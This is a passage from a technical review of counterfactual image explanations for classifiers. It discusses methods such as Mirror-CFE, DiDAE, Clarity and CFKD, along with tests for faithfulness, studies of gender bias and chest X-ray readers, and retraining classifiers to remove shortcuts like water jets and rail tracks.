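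Chowdhury and colleagues check for adversarial noise by blurring the finished image and classifying it again. On digits, 99% of Mirror-CFE's images kept the target class after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT, a method that uses a separate generator. But the blur test can miss adversarial changes. On pictures of blood cells, 99% of the images from an ordinary pixel attack also passed. So did 99% of Mirror-CFE's first flipped images, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe the example they show as adversarial.

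Mirror-CFE measures faithfulness by comparing the intended probability with the one the classifier gives the decoded image, and the average difference is below 3 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the decoder is trained to minimize the same difference, and adversarial noise could also make it small. The learned-prior objection still applies, because the classifier's features may not record details the classifier ignores, so the decoder has to supply them from what it learned in training. Mirror-CFE also needs a classifier that averages its last feature maps over the whole image, which transformers rarely do.

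### Editing a foundation model's features

Bender and colleagues published a method called Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE) in October 2026. Its code comes from a frozen foundation model, often CLIP. A foundation model is a large pretrained network that people reuse for many tasks. A diffusion decoder learns to turn the model's features back into images, so one decoder can serve many classifiers.

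The edits come from a dictionary of directions in the feature space. If the training images have labels for attributes such as hair colour, the program can align directions with those attributes. Otherwise it can use the directions in which the features vary most, or train a sparse autoencoder, which describes each image with a few entries from a long list. For natural photographs, Bender and colleagues use a public dictionary with 6,144 directions.

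To explain a classifier f, the program fits a linear model that predicts f's scores from the foundation model's features. It then moves one direction at a time to the limit of its normal range, and decodes the image if the linear model predicts that f's answer will change. An edit counts as a verified flip if f does change its answer and encoding the image again shows that the chosen feature moved the right way.

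In a test with a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, ranking directions by the imitation alone would have given far too much importance to one with the automatic name "hertfordshire". The imitation predicted 309 flips for that direction, the second-highest number, but only four passed both checks. For a direction that adds or removes a water jet, the imitation predicted 444 flips, f changed its answer on 109 of the decoded images, and 92 of those also passed the second check.

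Encoding the edited image again confirms only that the intended value changed. The image may have changed in many other ways, and Bender and colleagues found that some edits on ImageNet recomposed the whole scene. DiDAE also can't show a feature that the classifier f uses if the foundation model doesn't encode it or the dictionary has no direction for it.

### Training a new classifier on the codes

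*Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2022) avoids the mismatch by replacing the classifier with a group of small classifiers, trained directly on a VAE's codes, and averaging their predictions. The search can then follow the gradient in the latent space without going through the decoder, so each gradient can be computed up to ten times as fast.

Training the classifier on latent codes instead of pixels also makes the search more stable. Theobald and colleagues moved along a straight line between the codes of two digits and recorded the predicted probability. For classifiers trained on pixels, the probability jumped and sometimes rose and fell several times. It changed more smoothly for classifiers trained on the codes. They suggest that a VAE squeezes the unrealistic images between two classes into a thin layer of latent space. A search can then cross the classifier's decision boundary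 and stop before the image looks like the new class.

However, the resulting images explain the new classifiers and provide little information about the classifier someone wanted to understand. On MNIST, the new classifiers made about four times as many mistakes as classifiers of the same overall size trained on pixels, with an average accuracy of 96% compared with 99%. Theobald and colleagues state that Clarity isn't a tool for debugging an external classifier. It suits a project that can choose an interpretable classifier from the start.

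Even then, the explanation may be incomplete. The encoder is a neural network too, so pixel noise can change the code it produces, and therefore the prediction, in ways that the decoded image doesn't show. Encoding the finished picture may also give a different code from the one the search ended with.

### Run the classifier on the final pixels

All of these methods still need testing. The easiest test is to save the finished image and score it with the original classifier, which catches flips that depended on an imitation of f or on values lost in rounding.

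An adversarial image passes this test by design, so passing doesn't show that the visible change caused the flip. To check, one can make only the change named in the caption to the reconstruction and score the image again. If the caption says that a longer stroke turned a 4 into a 9, but the longer stroke alone barely moves the score, something else in the image caused most of the change in the score.

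A flip that transfers to a second classifier may still depend on a pattern that nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained five architectures on relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from the invisible patterns were also fooled most often by other adversarial images.

### Repeat the search with another autoencoder

A change that appears with several autoencoders is less likely to be a peculiarity of one of them. The autoencoders should differ in more than their random starting weights, for example in loss, training images and bottleneck size, which changed the explanations in Cohen and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

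Another useful test is to keep the autoencoder and change the classifier. Cohen and colleagues did this with two chest X-ray classifiers for enlarged hearts. The explanation for one classifier changed mostly one side of the heart, while the explanation for the other changed both sides. The autoencoder was the same, so the difference must have come from the classifiers.

Agreement between autoencoders can still mislead. Two that minimize squared error will probably both erase a small nodule, and two trained on the same faces will both narrow the eyes when they add a smile. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because autoencoders that scale slant and stroke length differently in their latent spaces can show different but equally real sensitivities of the same classifier.

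### Randomize the classifier's weights

An explanation of a trained classifier should change if we replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers. For example, the gradient of a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with respect to its input is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test for deep networks. The test randomizes layers either one at a time or cumulatively from the output layer backward, and compares each new explanation with the original.

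Cohen and colleagues ran the cumulative version on Latent Shift and three gradient-based methods. They converted each sequence of images into a map of the largest change at every pixel and measured its correlation with the map for the trained classifier. The correlation fell fastest for Latent Shift. Guided backpropagation, a method that ignores negative gradients, gave a very similar map even after a significant fraction of the network no longer had its trained weights.

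This is good evidence that Latent Shift's images depend on the classifier, but not that they describe it correctly. A method that made a new random change to the code on every run would also lose its correlation at once. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) similarly shows that explanations can score well because they contain random factors. It also shows that randomizing from the top leaves some properties of the network's activations nearly unchanged, so a good explanation may rightly stay somewhat similar. The fastest fall in correlation therefore isn't necessarily the best result. Running the search twice with the same weights would at least show how much of the fall is due to noise in the method.

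A latent search needs one more control, because the decoder favours some changes whatever the classifier. Suppose the decoder stretches changes in slant by a factor of 3 and changes in nine other directions by a factor of 1. A gradient step in the latent space then multiplies the slant component of the classifier's gradient by 3² = 9, so if that gradient is random, slant accounts for about 81/90, or 90%, of the squared change in the image. Explanations of two unrelated random classifiers would both consist mostly of slant. Averaging the results for several random classifiers gives a baseline for the decoder's bias, and only a departure from that baseline is much evidence about f. The searches should all move the same distance in the latent space, since a random classifier may never reach the target score.

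### Plant a known shortcut

Randomization shows whether the classifier matters. To test whether the search can find a particular feature the classifier uses, one can plant a shortcut by adding a mark to most training images of one class and training a new classifier on the altered training set. One then adds and removes the mark on test images to confirm that this classifier relies on it. The last step is to run the latent search and count how often the mark appears or disappears.

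For the fireboat test, Bender and colleagues selected training images so that water jets predicted the class, and DiDAE ranked the jet first. In another test, each image contained several three-digit numbers. The classifier had to detect 128, and 713 served as the shortcut. Of the roughly 1,000 directions in the dictionary, those for 128 and 713 were the top two, and no other direction had a verified flip.

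These tests were easier than finding an unknown shortcut. The researchers used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training images, so they knew in advance that the dictionary contained the shortcut. They therefore treat the result as a check of the ranking rather than a discovery. In the number test, they had trained the encoder on the known contents of the images.

Planting a second shortcut that the decoder can't draw, such as faint speckle, would show what happens when the search misses a shortcut, as it should here. For instance, the drawable share might fall, or larger visible changes might be needed to change the classifier's answer. Finding a planted mark still doesn't prove that the original classifier has no other shortcuts, particularly weaker or harder-to-draw ones.

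### Insert the feature into real photographs

The most direct test does not use the generator. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues studied what makes an ImageNet classifier mistake a bee for a fly. They adjusted the inner layers of an image generator to produce patches that caused this mistake on many photographs. The patches contained colourful balls, which suggested that the classifier classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly.

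The patches alone couldn't prove that the classifier uses what people see in them, because the search that made them might also have added a pattern people can't see. So the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light, which has coloured circles, into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Nobody had optimized the photograph to fool the classifier, so a hidden pattern from the search can't explain the result.

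Pasting in a photograph doesn't usually have such a strong effect. When Casper and colleagues used pictures of a target class as patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. But the researchers selected their successful examples. They chose the motifs by eye, allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for most attacks, and showed the six photographs out of 50 on which each attack worked best. They call their evaluation a proof of concept. A stricter test would fix the patch in advance and report the average over all 50 photographs. It would also paste unrelated objects of the same size in the same places, because covering part of the bee could itself lower the score for "bee".

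A failed insertion doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature, because the feature's effect can depend on the rest of the image. Some features also can't be inserted without changing other parts of the image. A longer stroke is easy to draw by hand on a hundred original 4s, but enlarging the heart in an X-ray also alters the lungs around it. For features like this, one can compare real X-rays taken on similar scanners, from patients who are similar in age and posture but differ in heart size, although the patients may also differ in unrecorded ways.

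## Using the images to find bias, repair models and help readers

A counterfactual image can pass all of these tests and still be useless. Some researchers have therefore measured what people gain from the images, such as finding a bias, fixing a classifier or noticing a wrong prediction. The largest measured benefits come from fixing classifiers, although most of those experiments used a second network in place of a person.

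### A test for gender bias

In 2018, Joshi and colleagues tested whether classifiers that should judge only hair colour also respond to gender. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond in CelebA photographs. The ordinary classifier learned from all the black-haired and blond faces, and the biased one learned from a selection in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person was a woman.

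For each face, they searched for a counterfactual with the other hair colour and used a separate gender classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed. It changed in 17% of the counterfactuals for the ordinary classifier and 43% for the biased one.

This test would be circular if the gender classifier relied on hair colour. To reduce that risk, Joshi and colleagues adjusted the classifier until its error rates were the same for black-haired and blond faces. The adjustment slightly lowered its accuracy, from 99.7% to 98.9% for black-haired faces. However, equal error rates on real photographs don't guarantee equal error rates on decoded images.

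The results differ greatly between groups. The table shows how often the predicted gender changed, grouped by the hair colour and gender of the original face.

| Original face | Ordinary classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |

The generator may account for part of these figures. The overall averages imply that only about 6% of the blond people in the photographs were men. A generator trained on such photographs had few examples of blond men, so when the search makes a black-haired man blond, the generator may produce a woman regardless of what the classifier responds to. The ordinary classifier's 45.5% could come from an association between blond hair and women in the generator, in the classifier, or in both.

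The figures for blond women are better evidence of bias in the classifier. About half of the black-haired people were women, so the generator should be able to darken a woman's hair without making her look like a man. It nearly always managed this with the ordinary classifier, but with the biased one it made half of the women look like men.

For blond men, the two classifiers gave almost the same result. The biased classifier associates dark hair with men, so its bias shouldn't lead the search to change a blond man's gender when darkening his hair. The gender changes may instead come from reconstruction, since the generator was trained on so few blond men. Joshi and colleagues compared each counterfactual with the original photograph rather than the reconstruction, so their figures can't show whether reconstruction is the cause.

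Comparing the two percentages is more informative than looking at either alone because both classifiers were tested with the same autoencoder. The generator's tendencies affect both results, so they can't explain the 26-point difference by themselves. But subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't remove the generator's effect exactly. If the search has to move further to change the biased classifier's answer, the generator may also change other features more. It would help to report how far the codes moved.

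Joshi and colleagues define a classifier as confounded with gender if the share of changed genders exceeds a chosen threshold. Both classifiers would meet this definition at a threshold of 10%, but only the biased one would at 20%. There is no good way to choose between these thresholds without a baseline for the generator.

### Attribute scores for many images

The gender test requires someone to suspect gender first. Goldwasser and Hooker check many attributes at once. They train a predictor hₐ for each labelled attribute a, such as lipstick or glasses, and score the change from an image x to its counterfactual x′:

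φₐ = (hₐ(x′) − hₐ(x)) / rₐ

Here rₐ is the range of values the attribute can take, which is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute. If the predicted probability of lipstick rises from 0.2 to 0.7, lipstick gets a score of 0.5.

They summarise a classifier by averaging the scores over many images, after reversing the sign for images that the search moved out of the class. Suppose one search makes a face "young" and raises lipstick by 0.5, while another makes a different face "not young" and lowers lipstick by 0.3. A plain average would be 0.1, because the scores partly cancel. With the second sign reversed, the average is 0.4, which reflects that more lipstick goes with "young" in both searches.

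The predictors take little compute because they work on latent codes instead of pixels. Goldwasser and Hooker fitted a logistic regression for each attribute on the codes of 10,000 CelebA faces. Their generator, StyleGAN3, has no encoder, so they found each face's code by optimization.

They averaged 100 counterfactuals for each of three classifiers, which predicted whether a person was young, attractive or male. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows pushed the predictions towards "young", "attractive" and "female". Bushy eyebrows and lower cheekbones also pushed them towards "young", and a slender nose and lower weight pushed them towards "attractive". Facial hair pushed them towards "male".

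The scores can't show a change that has no label. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the most obvious change was that the person's hair became short, but CelebA has no label for hair length. Wavy hair, the nearest available label, appeared among the top attributes instead. Someone should therefore look at a sample of the images before relying on the averages.

As in the gender test, the generator can affect the scores, for example by adding lipstick whenever it adds makeup. The attribute predictors may also confuse the two, because they learned from photographs in which makeup and lipstick often appear together.

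Goldwasser and Hooker repeated the analysis for simpler classifiers, logistic regressions that predict youth, attractiveness and gender directly from the codes. They used the same 100 images, generator and attribute predictors. Facial hair now appeared among the top five attributes for both youth and attractiveness. In one example, making a woman look older also shortened her hair. They conclude that the simpler youth classifier had confused old age with masculinity. They also changed the codes by a different method, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference in results.

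### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

Attribute scores are meant for engineers, but Cohen and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help doctors decide when to trust a classifier. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each reviewed 240 positive predictions on chest X-rays, 40 for each of six diseases. Half were false positives, in which the classifier had predicted a disease that was absent according to the image's label.

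The radiologists saw every prediction twice, once with three gradient-based maps and once with a Latent Shift video and a map made from it. Each time they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. They also rated whether the classifier was using the correct feature.

| Predictions | Average change in confidence with Latent Shift | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | +0.15 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
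| False positives | +0.04 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. The increase for true positives is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it is small on a five-point scale.

This doesn't show that the radiologists got better at detecting errors. That would require their confidence in false positives to fall, or at least the gap between their confidence in true and false positives to widen clearly. The gap widened by 0.11 points. With 240 ratings in each group, the standard error of that change is about 0.09 if we treat the ratings as independent, so a change this large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other isn't.

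Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in the false positives, and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence. They add that some labels may have been wrong, in which case some "false positives" were correct. The study measured only confidence and didn't have the radiologists make a diagnosis with and without the explanation, which would have shown directly whether they made fewer mistakes.

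The gradient maps are also a weak baseline. Bender and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on DiDAE, cite user studies in which such maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up, breaks down the same experiment by disease and adds no new readers. The results were best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The video then showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious.

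The example with the port is a convincing account of how a counterfactual could expose an error, but the numerical evidence is weaker. Each disease has only 40 ratings of true positives and 40 of false positives, and with six diseases, one or two will look good by chance. Since every disease had the same number of images, we can also calculate the average change in the radiologists' confidence for the other four. It rose by about 0.1 for both true and false positives, so for those diseases the videos seem to have made the radiologists more confident regardless of whether the classifier was right.

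The radiologists' comments may be more valuable than their ratings. One was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, just because it saw a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a classifier that relies on them would do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. The explanations for pneumothorax also fit this suspicion, since their overlap with the area experts had marked was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the classifier's input was too small to show the fine detail at the edge of the lung. They didn't test whether the classifier relied on the tubes, for example by removing them from some images.

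### Retraining on counterfactuals

An engineer who finds a shortcut like the chest tube can use the counterfactuals to remove it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method for this, abbreviated CFKD. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.) The method works as follows:

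1. For each training image, search for a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to another class.
2. Have a teacher compare it with the original and decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If the feature has changed, discard the counterfactual. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training set with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the larger training set, and repeat if necessary.

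For example, suppose a hair-colour classifier relies partly on gender. A search that starts from a photograph of a blond woman may make her look like a man but leave her hair blond, and this changes the classifier's output to "not blond". The teacher labels the new picture "blond" because the hair hasn't changed, and the picture is added to the training set. This adds blond men, whom the original photographs lacked.

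If the search changes hair and gender together, the teacher has to discard the counterfactual, and the classifier learns nothing from it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends making several counterfactuals for each image, each ideally changing only one concept.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tried CFKD on a practical toxicology problem. To find out whether a chemical harms the ovaries, researchers count two kinds of follicle in rat tissue. A growing follicle has extra layers of cells around the egg, while a primordial follicle has a single flat layer. Growing follicles are also usually larger, so a classifier can do well using size alone.

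Of the 1,507 images, 776 showed small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. Classifying every small follicle as primordial and every large one as growing would be right 82% of the time. Average group accuracy makes reliance on this shortcut easier to detect because it gives each of the four groups equal weight. The size rule scores only 50% on this measure, since it is always right for two groups and always wrong for the other two.

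The original classifier had an average group accuracy of 65.9%, and CFKD raised it to 83.9%. The best competing method reached 79.8%, although the experimenters had given it each image's group label. In the examples shown, counterfactuals made before the repair changed the follicle's size, while those made afterwards changed the cells around the egg.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the hospital an image came from can be a clue to the diagnosis, a competing method reached 81.3% and CFKD reached 78.7%.

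### Who the teacher was

In most of these experiments the teacher was an "oracle", another network that had learned from data without the shortcut. An oracle makes an experiment easy to run and repeat, but an engineer with a real problem rarely has one, because anyone with enough data to train an oracle could train the classifier on those data instead.

An oracle can also output a class for an image that a person can't interpret, so success with an oracle doesn't show that a person could have given the same feedback.

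Bender, Delzer and colleagues used a human teacher in one test on the Square images, where the square's brightness defines the class and the background's brightness is the shortcut. The human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. A teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the classifier to chance-level performance.

They conclude from the random teacher's failure that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not from more training images. But a random teacher also adds wrongly labelled images, which would harm any classifier. A better control in the same paper adds images altered by a diffusion model without regard to the classifier. On a version of Square with a stronger shortcut, this control raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD raised it to 94.5%.

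### The gain measure

Improvements are hard to compare when classifiers start from different accuracies. The gain measures what share of the errors the repair removed:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A classifier whose accuracy goes from 60% to 80% has a gain of 50%, and so does one that goes from 96% to 98%. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier worse. Accuracy has to be measured on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class, or averaged over groups. Otherwise a classifier could score well by continuing to use the shortcut.

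The table shows the gains for SCE and DiDAE. Bender and colleagues measured SCE's gains on data without the shortcut's correlation, while DiDAE's are in average group accuracy.

| Method | Task | Shortcut | Teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | Square | Background brightness | Simulated | 93.4% |
| SCE | Smiling, ResNet-18 | Copyright tag | Simulated | 69.6% |
| SCE | Smiling, vision transformer | Copyright tag | Simulated | 30.9% |
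| SCE | Tumour tissue | Hospital | Simulated | 22.0% |
| DiDAE | Presence of the number 128 | The number 713 | Simulated | 48.7% |
| DiDAE | Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | Simulated | 16.3% |
| DiDAE | Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | Human | 58.4% |
| DiDAE | Freight or passenger car | Rail tracks | Human | 21.6% |

SCE did better than ACE, DiME and FastDiME on all four of its tasks. On smiling faces with the copyright tag, the ResNet-18's gain was 37.8% with ACE, 8.3% with FastDiME and 3.0% with DiME. DiME had flipped nearly as many of those images as SCE, so a high flip rate does not reliably predict whether counterfactuals will help repair a classifier.

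Gains from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method and dataset. On the Square dataset, DiME's gain was 9.3% in the SCE paper and averaged 69.1% over four runs in the DiDAE paper. The DiDAE paper notes that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. A high gain therefore doesn't mean that most of a method's counterfactuals are good.

SCE edits pixels and DiDAE edits a foundation model's features, so none of these repairs used a gradient search on a plain autoencoder's codes. The closest comparison in the DiDAE paper is a diffusion autoencoder that moves every code in the same direction by a fixed amount. It gained nothing on Square and an average of 5.0% on a hair-colour task, with large differences between runs. DiDAE gained 35.5% on that task. A search that computed a new direction for each face might do better, but these results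 don't show whether it would.

### Freight cars and rail tracks

The freight car example is the closest to ordinary engineering work because nobody planted the shortcut. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to separate freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. DiDAE ranked features by how often changing them flipped the classifier's prediction. Rail tracks came second and graffiti third. Earlier research had identified graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

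The counterfactuals also showed that the feature's automatic name, "tracks", was inaccurate. The feature is a view straight down the railway line, often with no train in it, and the classifier classified this empty track as a freight car.

The teacher was the paper's first author, who looked at pairs of images for each feature and marked the feature as relevant or misleading. One decision then applied to every counterfactual made with that feature. With ten features and 100 images for each, this takes ten decisions instead of 1,000. Judging whole features can reduce the benefit if a feature mixes several changes. On the hair-colour task, it gave a gain of 20.9%, compared with 32.7% when an oracle judged each image.

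After one round of retraining, accuracy averaged over the four groups (both kinds of car, with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is a 21.6% reduction in average error, but there were few errors to correct. The test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier got one of each wrong. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The result shows that the procedure can find and target an unknown shortcut, but it is weak evidence that the repair made the classifier more reliable.

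The fireboat test gives stronger evidence for the repair, although the researchers had planted that shortcut themselves. Average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Nearly all of the improvement was on pictures without a water jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. On pictures with a jet, it rose from 98.8% to 99.3%. A classifier that stops relying on the jet should improve in this way.
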